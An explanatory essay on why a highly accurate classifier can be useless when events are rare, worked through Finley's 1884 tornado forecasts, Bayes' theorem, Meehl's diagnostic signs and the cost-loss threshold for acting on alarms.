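# When a highly accurate classifier is not worth using: base rates, the costs of errors, and the limits of accuracy

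## What accuracy counts, and how saying "no" every time can win

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into "yes" and "no". Examples include medical tests, storm warnings, airport gate alarms and a trader's call that prices will rise tomorrow. A classifier's accuracy is the share of all its answers, both yes and no, that are correct. Accuracy is easy to compute and understand, which is probably why it appears so often in advertisements. It is also easy to misread, because when the thing a classifier looks for is rare, a rule that always says "no" will be right nearly all the time. A classifier can therefore be very accurate and still not be worth using.

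People use accuracy as a proxy for whether they will do better by acting on a classifier's answers than by ignoring them. To judge whether a classifier is worth using, they also need to know mainly how often the event occurs among the cases at hand and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Scientists worked out much of this in the 1880s, in an argument over tornado forecasts, and forecasting textbooks still use the numbers from that argument.

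### Finley's tornado forecasts

From March to May 1884, John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, ran an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. Twice a day, he used that day's weather maps to classify conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States as "favorable" or "unfavorable" for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. When checking the results, he treated "favorable" as a forecast of a tornado and "unfavorable" as a forecast of none. He counted a tornado forecast as correct if someone saw a funnel cloud whose path lay clearly inside the district during the forecast period. He published the results that July.

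Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, a history of the argument that followed, pools all 2,803 forecasts into four counts:

| | Tornado seen | No tornado seen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

A table like this is called a confusion matrix, and it shows how often each combination of a yes-or-no prediction and a yes-or-no outcome occurred. The event, or positive case, is what the forecaster is trying to predict, which here is a tornado in one district during one forecast period. Finley had 28 true positives (he forecast a tornado and one came), 72 false positives (he forecast a tornado and none came), 23 false negatives (he forecast no tornado and one came) and 2,680 true negatives (he forecast no tornado and none came). Five rates follow from these counts.

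| Measure | What it is | Finley's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | The share of all cases in which the event occurs; medicine calls it prevalence | 51 / 2,803 = 1.8% |
| Accuracy | The share of all predictions that are correct | (28 + 2,680) / 2,803 = 96.6% |
| Sensitivity | The share of real events that the classifier flags | 28 / 51 = 54.9% |
| Specificity | The share of non-events that the classifier leaves unflagged | 2,680 / 2,752 = 97.4% |
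| False-positive rate | The share of non-events that the classifier flags; one minus specificity | 72 / 2,752 = 2.6% |

The denominator of sensitivity is the 51 tornadoes, so Finley's false alarms don't affect it. The denominator of specificity and the false-positive rate is the 2,752 quiet cases. Accuracy is the only one of the five measures that counts both kinds of correct answer together, and it was the only one Finley reported. He called it the "percentage of verification" and gave it by district and by month. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather-research centre, notes that some districts reached 100% for all three months, which a district can do by having no tornadoes and no alarms.

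The counts are less exact than they look. Finley admitted that his 800 or so reporting stations could not cover the territory and that the reports were still incomplete when he wrote. If nobody saw a tornado in a district where he had forecast none, it was counted as a correct "no". H. A. Hazen, a contemporary who studied Finley's later forecasts, complained in *Verification of Tornado Predictions* that a tornado just outside the district named in the forecast counted against the forecaster twice, as a false alarm in that district and a miss in the next. Hazen was writing about a rival scoring method, but the four counts have the same flaw. Better reporting would have moved some cases from one cell to another, but it would not have answered the objection that Finley's readers raised almost at once.

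### Gilbert's reply

In August 1884 the journal *Science* printed a letter signed only "G". G pointed out that Finley's high percentage came mostly from correctly predicting no tornado, and that an "ignoramus in tornado studies" could average 95% by predicting none for a whole season. G argued that the value of expert work lies in what it achieves beyond that. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, suspects that G was the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert, though nothing in the literature confirms it.

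Gilbert certainly wrote the fuller reply, *Finley's Tornado Predictions*, published in the same journal in September, two months after Finley's paper. Halbert (2021), in *Library Series*, reproduces the opening of this friendly piece, in which Gilbert calls the forecasts encouraging and asks readers not to think he undervalues them. He then calculates that forecasting "no tornado" for every district and period would have been right in all 2,752 cases without a tornado and wrong in the 51 others. That is an accuracy of 98.2%, against Finley's 96.6%.

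A predictor that gives the same answer every time is a constant rule. A constant "no" agrees with Finley on the 2,703 occasions when he also said "no", so the whole difference in accuracy comes from the 100 occasions when he said "tornado". He was right on 28 of those and the constant rule was right on the other 72, so the constant rule gets 44 more answers right overall. By the same reasoning, any classifier is more accurate than a constant "no" only if its true positives outnumber its false positives, meaning that more than half of its alarms are right.

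Finley's monthly figures, which Murphy also gives, illustrate this condition. The last column below is calculated from the same counts. In May, some forecasts covered eight hours and others sixteen.

| Forecasts | Number | Alarms right | Alarms wrong | Finley's accuracy | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 771 | 6 | 37 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| April | 934 | 11 | 14 | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| May, eight-hour | 558 | 8 | 2 | 98.6% | 97.5% |
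| May, sixteen-hour | 540 | 3 | 19 | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| All | 2,803 | 28 | 72 | 96.6% | 98.2% |

Gilbert wrote that the constant rule did better in each of the periods Finley had published. That is true for each month as a whole. But in the eight-hour forecasts for May, eight of Finley's ten alarms were right, and he beat the constant rule by about a percentage point. The set is small and he still missed six tornadoes, so it is weak evidence for his method. It does show that a forecaster of rare events can beat the constant rule, but he has to be sparing with alarms.

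Finley plainly knew something about tornadoes. If he had scattered his 100 alarms at random over the 2,803 cases, he could have expected about two to coincide with a tornado. In fact, 28 did. Always predicting "no" necessarily misses all 51 tornadoes, yet it has higher accuracy than Finley's forecasts. This is because accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed tornado as one error each, although people who live in a tornado district would not consider them equally bad.

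Finley's critics agreed that the percentage was no good but disagreed somewhat about why. Gilbert thought the fallacy was to treat forecasts of a rare event and forecasts of its absence as equally difficult. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle made the broader objection that nothing of value could come from averaging the success rates of two such different classes of prediction. He wrote in 1888 that Finley had done his arithmetic correctly and had thereby supplied a "striking and, perhaps, much-needed illustration of the worthlessness of such computations". Several critics proposed replacements. Gilbert's score left out the 2,680 correct "no" forecasts and gave Finley 23%. The logician C. S. Peirce proposed another score and a formula for the average profit per forecast.

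In May 1886 the New Zealand Times' *Predicting Tornadoes* still reported, citing a circular from a reporter for the US Signal Service, that 3,201 of 3,228 "predictions of tornadoes" made in 1884 had come true, which would be an accuracy of 99.2%. The same sentence also mentions 38 predictions that tornadoes *would* occur, of which 18 came true. The 3,228 must therefore nearly all have been forecasts that no tornado would occur. The newspaper, or the circular before it, had misreported about three thousand correct forecasts of no tornado as successful predictions of tornadoes.

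### Accuracy as a weighted average

Doolittle's complaint about averaging has an exact form. Take any number of cases, N, and write *b* for the base rate. Then *b* × N of the cases are events, and the classifier gets a share of them right equal to its sensitivity. The other (1 − *b*) × N cases are non-events, and there its share of right answers equals its specificity. Add the two lots of right answers, divide by N, and the result is

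accuracy = *b* × sensitivity + (1 − *b*) × specificity.

Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, derive the same equation for medicine. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity, the ability to spot events, and specificity, the ability to recognize non-events. The weights depend on the base rate, *b*, not on the user's priorities. When events are rare, *b* is small and accuracy depends almost entirely on specificity.

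For Finley, the sum is 0.018 × 0.549 + 0.982 × 0.974, or 0.010 + 0.956. About one of his 96.6 percentage points of accuracy therefore came from tornadoes, and the rest came from quiet weather. If he had caught all 23 tornadoes he missed, with the same 72 false alarms, his accuracy would have risen by 0.8 of a point to 97.4%, still below the 98.2% he would have scored by always saying "no". Raising his specificity by one point, which means about 28 fewer false alarms over the three months, would have increased his accuracy more than perfect detection.

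A classifier that always says "no" has a sensitivity of zero, because it never flags anything, and a specificity of 100%, because it never raises a false alarm. Putting these values into the formula gives an accuracy of 1 − *b*, or one minus the base rate, so the rarer the event, the higher the accuracy. A classifier that always says "yes" has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, so its accuracy is *b*, and it is the baseline to beat when the event is common.

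*What (not) to expect when classifying rare events*, by Blagus and Goeman, gives a standard example. If 5% of cases are events, a classifier that labels every case a non-event is 95% accurate but detects no events. When events and non-events are equally common, the same classifier is only 50% accurate, which is obviously poor. Some classification problems in biology are far more imbalanced. Blagus and Goeman cite a database used for predicting which proteins interact, with 5,000 interacting pairs and 2,000,000 non-interacting pairs. Answering "no" for every pair in it is 99.75% accurate.

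An accuracy figure, whether 96.6% or 99%, is almost impossible to interpret unless the reader knows what the better of the two constant rules would score on the same cases. A classifier that scores lower than that rule may still be useful, as Finley's 28 hits show.

### The same test on different people

An internet commenter saw a pregnancy test advertised as "over 99% accurate" and proposed a rock marked "not pregnant" as a rival product. Applied to randomly chosen people, the rock is right more than 98% of the time, since fewer than 2% of them are pregnant at any given moment. It is cheaper than the test, never wears out, and is only about one percentage point less accurate. Another commenter replied that the makers presumably meant 99% among people who take a pregnancy test, and that the rock would be right for perhaps 70% of those people.

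The 70% is a guess, but the reply is sound. The rock has a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100% in both groups. Only the base rate differs: it is under 2% among people chosen at random and, if the guess is right, about 30% among people with some reason to wonder. If the real test had a sensitivity and a specificity of 99% each, its accuracy would be 99% in both groups, because an average of two equal numbers is the same whatever the weights. But its lead over the rock would be about one point in the first group and 29 points in the second.

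Most tests have different sensitivity and specificity, so their accuracy also changes with the base rate. Grunau and Linn discuss an exercise test for coronary heart disease, in which doctors record the heart's electrical activity while the patient exercises. Checked against X-ray images of the arteries, the test had a sensitivity of about 60% and a specificity of about 91%. Grunau and Linn apply those rates to three groups of patients, for whom doctors' suspicion of disease is low, medium or high. The accuracies of the constant rules in the table follow from the base rates.

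| Share of patients with the disease | Accuracy of the exercise test | Always "healthy" | Always "diseased" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.4% | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 75.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 63.1% | 10% | 90% |

Read down the second column alone and the test seems to do its best work in the low-risk group. Yet that is a group in which a constant rule beats it. In the middle group, where its accuracy is some 14 points lower, it beats both constant rules by about 25 points. Someone choosing where to use the test by its accuracy would pick the wrong place, or at least would pick it for a bad reason. (The test still has something to offer at 5%: among a thousand such patients it finds 30 of the 50 who are ill, and the constant "healthy" finds none.)

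In the formula, each extra percentage point of prevalence moves a point of weight from specificity to sensitivity. Accuracy therefore rises with prevalence if a test's sensitivity is higher than its specificity, and falls if its specificity is higher, as with the exercise test. *Dynamic performance and scenario-based screening strategy of six COPD questionnaires* (2025) reports both patterns among questionnaires that screen for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition. As the simulated prevalence rose from 5% to 95%, accuracy rose for four questionnaires, fell for one and hardly changed for the sixth. The gap between a questionnaire's highest and lowest accuracy ranged from 6 to 35 percentage points.

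An accuracy figure therefore describes a test used on a particular population, and that population may not resemble any outside the study. Researchers who evaluate a test often recruit one group of people known to be ill and another known to be well, and, as Grunau and Linn point out, budget and convenience can decide the size of each group. In the study behind the exercise-test figures, 227 of the 350 patients had the disease, and the overall accuracy was 71.1%. The same test would have had a different overall accuracy with a different mix of patients.

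Sensitivity and specificity depend partly on which cases are counted, so a user may not be able to take them from a study and simply apply the local base rate. Grunau and Linn's table assumes that the two rates stay fixed, which is often a fair approximation. Hazen came near this point in 1887. He observed that the chance of a tornado on any of the year's 365 days is very slight, but that it is vastly greater on some 50 special days when the weather favours tornadoes. He also objected to lumping together districts that see one tornado a year with districts that see thirty or more. A forecaster tested on the whole year gets thousands of easy quiet cases, while one tested only on the special days faces a higher base rate and harder quiet cases, in which the sky looks threatening but no tornado forms.

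Suppose Finley had kept forecasting through the winter, in districts where nobody expects a tornado, and had correctly said "no tornado" another 10,000 times. His specificity would have risen from 97.4% to 99.4% and his accuracy from 96.6% to 99.3%, but he would still have missed the same 23 tornadoes.

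## How base rates decide what an alarm means

Finley's sensitivity was 55%, but a farmer who heard that he had forecast a tornado for the district would want to know how likely it was to come. Finley made 100 such forecasts and 28 came true, so the chance was 28%. This is the predictive value (computer scientists call it precision), the share of flagged cases that are real events. Sensitivity instead divides the 28 successes by the 51 tornadoes that occurred. When events are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce many more alarms than events.

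### Counting people

The easiest way to get from sensitivity to predictive value is to imagine a large group of people and count the correct and false alarms. *The Law of Chance as Applied to Diagnostic Tests* (1914), an article for doctors, did this for an imaginary blood test for polio or meningitis that was right 95% of the time. Of 1,000 feverish patients, 20 have the disease, and the test flags 19 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 who have some other fever. So 49 of the 68 positive results, or 72%, are wrong.

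The article also explained why doctors seldom noticed. New tests were expensive and troublesome, so doctors mostly ordered them for patients who probably had the disease anyway. If a doctor tests 900 patients who are ill and 100 who turn out to be well, a test that is right for 90% of each group will give 820 positive results, and only 10 will be wrong. When doctors use tests on patients like these, "experience gradually leads to a firm conviction of their value". But if a doctor then gives the same test to everyone in a practice where 10% have the disease, half the positive results will be wrong.

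Now take a better test, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 99% each, and give it to a million people.

| Base rate | People with the disease | True alarms | False alarms | Predictive value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% | 99% |

From each row to the next, the number of true alarms falls tenfold, while the number of false alarms hardly changes because nearly everyone is healthy in all three populations. Accuracy stays at 99% throughout, so it does not show that an alarm is equally likely to be true or false in the first population and almost certainly false in the third.

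### Bayes' theorem

The same count works for any test. In a group with base rate *b*, true alarms make up *b* × sensitivity of all cases and false alarms make up (1 − *b*) × false-positive rate. The predictive value is the first of these divided by their sum:

predictive value = *b* × sensitivity / [*b* × sensitivity + (1 − *b*) × false-positive rate].

This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, with an alarm as the evidence. It is easier to use with odds, meaning the chance that something is so divided by the chance that it isn't. A base rate of 1 in 100 is odds of 1 to 99. Dividing true alarms by false alarms gives

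odds after the alarm = odds before × (sensitivity / false-positive rate).

The ratio in brackets, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely an alarm is for a real event than for a non-event. For the test in the table it is 0.99 / 0.01, or 99. An alarm therefore turns odds of 1 to 99 into 1 to 1, odds of 1 to 999 into about 1 to 10, and odds of 1 to 9,999 into about 1 to 101. Finley's ratio was about 21, so an alarm turned his starting odds of 51 to 2,752 into 28 to 72.

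People are bad at judging what an alarm means, even when it is part of their job. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, describe a study in which Casscells and two colleagues questioned 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School. They asked for the chance that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test has a false-positive rate of 5%. The answer is about 2%, assuming the test catches every case. Eleven people gave that answer, and almost half said 95%, which is the test's specificity.

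Tversky and Kahneman asked people about a hit-and-run by a cab in a city where one company's green cabs make up 85% of the total and another's blue cabs make up 15%. A witness, who can tell the colours apart 80% of the time, says the cab was blue. The odds that it was blue are 15/85 × 80/20, or 12 to 17, a 41% chance. The typical answer was 80%, as if the mix of cabs didn't matter. In another version, the companies were the same size but green cabs were involved in 85% of the accidents. The calculation is identical, but the median answer fell to 60%. People seem readier to use a base rate when it suggests a cause, such as reckless drivers at the green company.

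*Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found that many surgeons still neglected base rates to some degree. One of its scenarios concerns a suspected fracture of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. If the chance of a fracture is 5% before the scan, and the scan is 85% sensitive and 75% specific, a positive result raises that chance only to about 15%.

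### A valid test that adds mistakes

Meehl and Rosen (1955) applied this reasoning to clinical psychology in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* reports that they had noticed their colleagues tended to treat a sign's sensitivity as if it were its predictive value. Meehl and Rosen argued that a psychological test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. Nobody could check this for most published tests, because the studies almost never reported base rates.

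*Wanted—A Good Cookbook* (Meehl, 1956) restated the argument with a numerical example. In a clinic where 10% of patients are psychotic, a test sign picks out 85% of the psychotic patients and wrongly flags 15% of the others. Among 1,000 patients, the sign misses 15 of the 100 who are psychotic and flags 135 of the 900 who are not, for a total of 150 mistakes. A psychologist who ignored the test and called nobody psychotic would make 100 mistakes.

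The sign is valid in the ordinary sense, since it appears far more often in psychotic patients than in others. Its error rate is 15% whatever the base rate, so in a different clinic, where between 15% and 85% of patients were psychotic, using it would lead to fewer mistakes than labeling every patient psychotic or labeling none.

A test that detects more cases can still make more mistakes overall. Meehl imagined a better index of schizophrenia that detects an extra 20% of schizophrenic patients but raises the false-positive rate by five percentage points. If a tenth of the patients are schizophrenic, the new index detects 20 more of them per 1,000 patients but wrongly labels 45 more patients as schizophrenic.

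Meehl saw the same problem with traits that nearly every patient has. An assessor could report that every psychiatric patient has some trouble relating emotionally to others and almost always be right, whatever the tests showed. Meehl proposed calling this kind of success the "Barnum effect".

### How low the false-positive rate has to be

A buyer may want to start from the other end, with a predictive value they could live with, and work out what the test must achieve. Rearranging the formula gives

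highest allowable false-positive rate = sensitivity × [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − predictive value) / predictive value].

For a sensitivity of 99%, the limits are as follows.

| Base rate | For half of alarms to be real | For 90% of alarms to be real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in about 1,010 | 1 in about 9,080 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,100 | 1 in 90,900 |

For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate has to be roughly as low as the base rate. Raising sensitivity helps little. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, raising sensitivity from 99% to 100% increases the predictive value from 9.0% to 9.1%, while halving the false-positive rate increases it to 16.5%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) gives a similar calculation for systems that warn people about faked callers. In its example, 47.6% of warnings are correct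 when 1% of calls are attacks. If only 0.1% of calls are attacks, the false-alarm rate has to be ten times lower to keep about the same share of warnings correct.

The same equation matters in arguments about fairness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits it to Chouldechova, who used it in 2017 to show that an imperfect classifier cannot have the same predictive value, false-positive rate and false-negative rate in groups whose base rates differ. If the base rate is 50% in one group and 30% in another, and predictive value and sensitivity are the same in both, the false-positive rate must be 2.3 times as high in the first group as in the second.

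### Showing that a rate is that low

Suppose a developer tries a test on *n* people known to be healthy and gets no false alarms. If the true false-positive rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit for *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5%. For small *p*, that limit is very nearly 3/*n*, which is known as the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, and give it as valid for more than 30 cases.

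For a 90% predictive value at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the false-positive rate must be below 1 in 9,080, as shown in the table. To show that a test meets this requirement, the developer needs to try it on about 27,000 healthy people without a single false alarm. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, showing that a test reaches the same predictive value takes about 273,000 healthy people. A trial on 300 healthy people with no false alarms shows only that the false-positive rate is probably below 1%. A test with a false-positive rate of 0.5% would have about a 22% chance of passing that trial, and at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 about five in six of its alarms would be false.

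Even these sample sizes are optimistic, because they assume the run produces no false alarms. A test whose true false-alarm rate equals the limit has only a 5% chance of producing none. If its true rate is a tenth of the limit, the chance is about 74%. One false alarm raises the upper limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer must then test over 50% more people to make the same claim.

The limit is a cautious bound and a poor estimate of the rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds in later predictions or decisions can backfire, and recommends using whatever else is known about the rate. A developer who understands why the test gives false alarms may have good reason to expect far fewer than 3 in *n*, but a run without false alarms isn't enough reason by itself.

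The rule of three also works for base rates. Meehl knew of an outpatient clinic that had treated about 5,000 patients over eight years without a suicide, so the suicide rate among such patients is probably below 6 in 10,000. Even at 6 in 10,000, a suicide sign as good as the psychosis sign above would be correct for about one in every 300 patients it flagged. Meehl doubted that scoring tests for suicide signs there was a good use of skilled time.

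### Test sets with too many events

A developer who tests 1,000 people at random for a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 can expect to find one case, which is too few to measure sensitivity. So developers collect known cases, and many test sets end up half cases and half non-cases. This is a reasonable way to measure sensitivity and specificity, but the predictive value on such a set applies only to a population in which half the people are ill. The 99% test has a predictive value of 99% on a balanced set and 9% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

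Anyone who knows the real base rate can easily make the correction. On a balanced set, the odds before the alarm are 1 to 1, so the odds after it equal the likelihood ratio, here 99 to 1. Multiplying that ratio by the real starting odds of 1 to 999 again gives odds of about 1 to 10.

Balanced data also hide trade-offs that arise when events are rare. Blagus and Goeman prove that on balanced data, a classifier with equal sensitivity and specificity also flags as many cases as there really are, and its positive and negative answers are equally likely to be correct. When events are rare, an imperfect classifier can have at most one of these three properties. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the 99% test still has equal sensitivity and specificity, but it flags about 11 people for every one who is ill.

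People who use a detector can rarely measure this, because they don't know which alarms are false. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, studied a case where it could be measured. To detect the effect of economic announcements on US stock-index futures, their detector flagged any time window in which the price jumped sharply within two minutes. Official calendars showed which windows contained an announcement. They ran the detector on three sets of windows.

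| Windows searched | Share with a real announcement | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| The Federal Reserve's meeting calendar | 100% | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month (jobs figures) | 82% | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month (inflation figures) | 10.5% | 18.3% |

Someone who had checked the detector on the first two sets would have expected about 95% of its alarms on the third to be right. The Federal Reserve's calendar had no quiet windows, so false alarms were impossible and the perfect score there could not be used to estimate the false-positive rate. That rate was about 36%, because the detector required a move ten times the typical one-second fluctuation, and random drift over two minutes is typically about eleven times that fluctuation. With a false-positive rate of 36%, Bayes' theorem predicts that 17.7% of alarms on the third set would be right, close to the 18.3% that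 Huang and colleagues measured.

### Testing twice

The obvious remedy for false alarms is to test the flagged people again. In the odds formula, a second positive result multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio again. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, two positives on the 99% test bring the odds to 99 × 99 to 999, and the predictive value rises from 9% to 91%. Requiring both results to be positive lowers sensitivity only from 99% to 98%.

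This assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, meaning that the second test is no more likely to flag a healthy person whom the first test flagged than any other healthy person. That is often false. According to the 1914 article, the Wassermann test, a blood test for syphilis, went wrong for two reasons. Well-qualified people disagreed about the result in 11 of 37 cases, and acid substances in the blood might also produce positives in patients without syphilis. A second reading can correct the first kind of error, but if the patient's blood caused the false positive, a second test will probably repeat it.

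Suppose half of the 99% test's false alarms have a lasting cause of this kind and the other half are due to chance. Of the 9,990 healthy people flagged in a million, 4,995 are certain to test positive again, as will about 50 of the rest. About 980 of the 990 true cases will also test positive again. The predictive value after two positives is therefore only 16%, and it would stay at 9% if every false alarm had a lasting cause.

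Different tests can share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of many language models and found that models often made the same mistake. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known link, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to have more correlated errors, which makes it harder to use one good model to check another.

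Majority votes are less accurate than expected for the same reason. If 15 voters are each right 75% of the time and vote independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

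### When most alarms are false

An alarm with a low predictive value can still be worth using. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* uses the 9% example to explain why doctors don't screen everyone for rare diseases, but also points out that most fire alarms are false. People tolerate those because leaving a building unnecessarily is a small nuisance, while staying in a burning one can be fatal. Likewise, a positive result that raises the chance of disease from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 11 justifies a second blood test but not surgery. Ho and colleagues similarly argue that the predictive value needed for warnings of faked callers depends on how much trouble an interruption causes and how much harm it prevents.

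Meehl's case for throwing the psychosis sign away also assumes that a false diagnosis and a missed one are equally bad. He said in a footnote that anyone who disagreed should put their own ratio into the formula. Compared with calling nobody psychotic, using the sign prevents 85 missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients and adds 135 false ones. It is therefore worth using if a missed diagnosis is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a false one.

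## When a classifier is worth using: weighing the costs of errors

The figure of 1.6 for Meehl's psychosis sign is based only on a comparison with diagnosing nobody. If a clinic considered missed diagnoses sufficiently worse than false alarms, it could treat every patient as psychotic and would not need the sign either.

### The threshold for acting

A fruit grower can protect trees from frost by spraying them with water. Suppose spraying costs $1,000 a night and protects the crop completely, while a frost on unsprayed trees destroys $10,000 of fruit. With two possible actions (spray or don't) and two possible states of the world (frost or no frost), there are four outcomes. A table of their costs is called a cost matrix.

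| | Frost | No frost |
|---|---|---|
| Spray | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Don't spray | $10,000 | $0 |

The grower can't choose the weather, so only the difference within each column matters. If there is a frost, having sprayed saves $9,000. Call this B, the gain from acting on a real event. If there is no frost, having sprayed wastes $1,000. Call this C, the cost of acting on a false alarm. When the probability of frost is *p*, spraying brings an average gain of *p* × B and an average cost of (1 − *p*) × C. The gain is larger when

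*p* > C / (B + C).

The right-hand side is the threshold, the probability above which the grower should act as if frost will come. Here it is 1,000 / 10,000, or 10%.

The threshold depends only on the benefit-cost ratio, B/C. A ratio of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a ratio of 9 gives 10% and a ratio of 99 gives 1%. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) derives the same rule for doctors, who weigh the benefit of treating someone ill against the harm of treating someone healthy. It notes that this weighing is usually subjective and varies between doctors and between patients.

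When a classifier answers only yes or no, we can estimate the probability of the event from the classifier's record. Tornadoes followed 28% of Finley's alarms, so 28% is a fair estimate of the chance of a tornado after an alarm. Anyone whose threshold for acting is 10% should act on such an alarm, even though it is probably false.

### Accuracy as the case of equal costs

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show exactly what accuracy assumes about costs. Write *c* for the threshold. Charge a classifier *c* for each false positive and 1 − *c* for each false negative, which keeps the two charges in the ratio C to B. Flores and colleagues call the average charge per case "regret". If B and C are equal, *c* is one half, every error costs half a point, and regret is half the error rate. It follows that

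accuracy = 1 − 2 × regret.

Finley made 95 errors in 2,803 forecasts, so his accuracy was 96.6% and his regret at equal costs was 1.7%. Ranking classifiers by accuracy is therefore correct for a user whose B equals C and who acts whenever the event is more likely than not, but other users may need a different ranking.

Few decisions have equal costs for both kinds of error. Flores and colleagues point out that equal costs in criminal sentencing would make a wrongful release exactly as bad as a wrongful imprisonment. Their other example is prostate cancer, where a missed case can lead to death and unnecessary treatment can cause erectile dysfunction. A patient who accepts treatment risks the side effect whether or not he needed it, so B is the harm of dying minus the harm of the side effect, while C is the harm of the side effect alone. B equals C only if erectile dysfunction is half as bad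 as death.

Accuracy is still the usual measure for yes-or-no classifiers. Flores and colleagues had a language model sort 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences by the measures each paper used for these classifiers. At the two conferences that weren't about health, accuracy was the most common measure and appeared in more than half the papers.

### Beating both constant rules

Someone without a classifier can still choose between never acting and always acting. A classifier is worth using only if it does better than both.

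Finley's forecasts differ from those of a forecaster who never warns only in his 100 alarms. The 28 correct ones each gain B and the 72 false ones each cost C, so his forecasts are better than never warning if B/C is more than 72/28, or about 2.6. His forecasts differ from those of a forecaster who warns every district in every period only on the 2,703 occasions when he said "no tornado". On those occasions he avoids 2,680 pointless warnings but misses 23 tornadoes, so his forecasts are better than always warning if B/C is less than 2,680/23, or about 117.

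Finley's forecasts were therefore worth using for anyone with a benefit-cost ratio between 2.6 and 117. Always forecasting "no" is more accurate but does worse than Finley's forecasts throughout that range. It has no value at any other ratio either, because people who follow it do what they would have done without a forecast. For Meehl's sign, the same two comparisons give a range from 1.6 to 51.

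The table below shows the gain over never warning, in units of C. Perfect forecasts would improve on the better of the two constant rules, and the last column gives the share of that improvement that Finley's forecasts achieve.

| B/C | Finley's forecasts | Always warning | Perfect forecasts | Finley's share of the possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −44 | −2,701 | 51 | −86% |
| 5 | 68 | −2,497 | 255 | 27% |
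| 20 | 488 | −1,732 | 1,020 | 48% |
| 54 | 1,439 | 0 | 2,752 | 52.3% |
| 100 | 2,728 | 2,348 | 5,100 | 14% |
| 200 | 5,528 | 7,448 | 10,200 | −70% |

In the first row, the two kinds of error count equally, as they do in accuracy, and the −44 is the number of correct answers by which Finley fell short of the constant "no". At a ratio of 200, a false alarm matters so little compared with a miss that warning everybody all the time is better than relying on Finley, who missed 23 tornadoes.

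Finley's share peaks at a ratio of 2,752/51, or about 54. At that ratio, 51 × B equals 2,752 × C, so all the tornadoes together matter as much as all the possible false alarms together. The two constant rules are then equally good, and a person without forecasts has no reason to prefer either. Finley gets 28/51 of the available gain and gives back 72/2,752 of it, which leaves 54.9% − 2.6%, or 52.3%. This is his sensitivity minus his false-positive rate, the score that Peirce proposed in 1884. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, gives the general result that the Peirce score is the largest share of the possible value that a yes-or-no forecast can deliver to any user. Users whose threshold equals the base rate get that share, and all others get less.

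In terms of thresholds, the range runs from 0.9%, the chance of a tornado after Finley said "no", to 28%, the chance after he said "tornado". The forecast doesn't change the right decision for anyone whose threshold is outside that range.

So far, B has been the average gain from warning a district in which a tornado then occurs, but districts were large. Murphy describes an 1887 paper in which G. E. Curtis pointed out that a warning for a larger area will cover more tornadoes but may be less useful if it alarms many more people for each one it helps. Suppose a tornado strikes one farm in a thousand in its district. For the average farmer to have a ratio of 54, the gain from warning a farmer whose land is hit would have to equal the loss from 54,000 false alarms. It's quite possible that Finley's forecasts were useful to a railway or telegraph company with property all over a district, but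 not to most of the farmers.

### From Peirce's profit to the cost-loss model

Peirce's two-page note of 1884, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, also contains a formula for the average profit per forecast:

average profit = (profit × true positives − loss × false positives) / number of forecasts.

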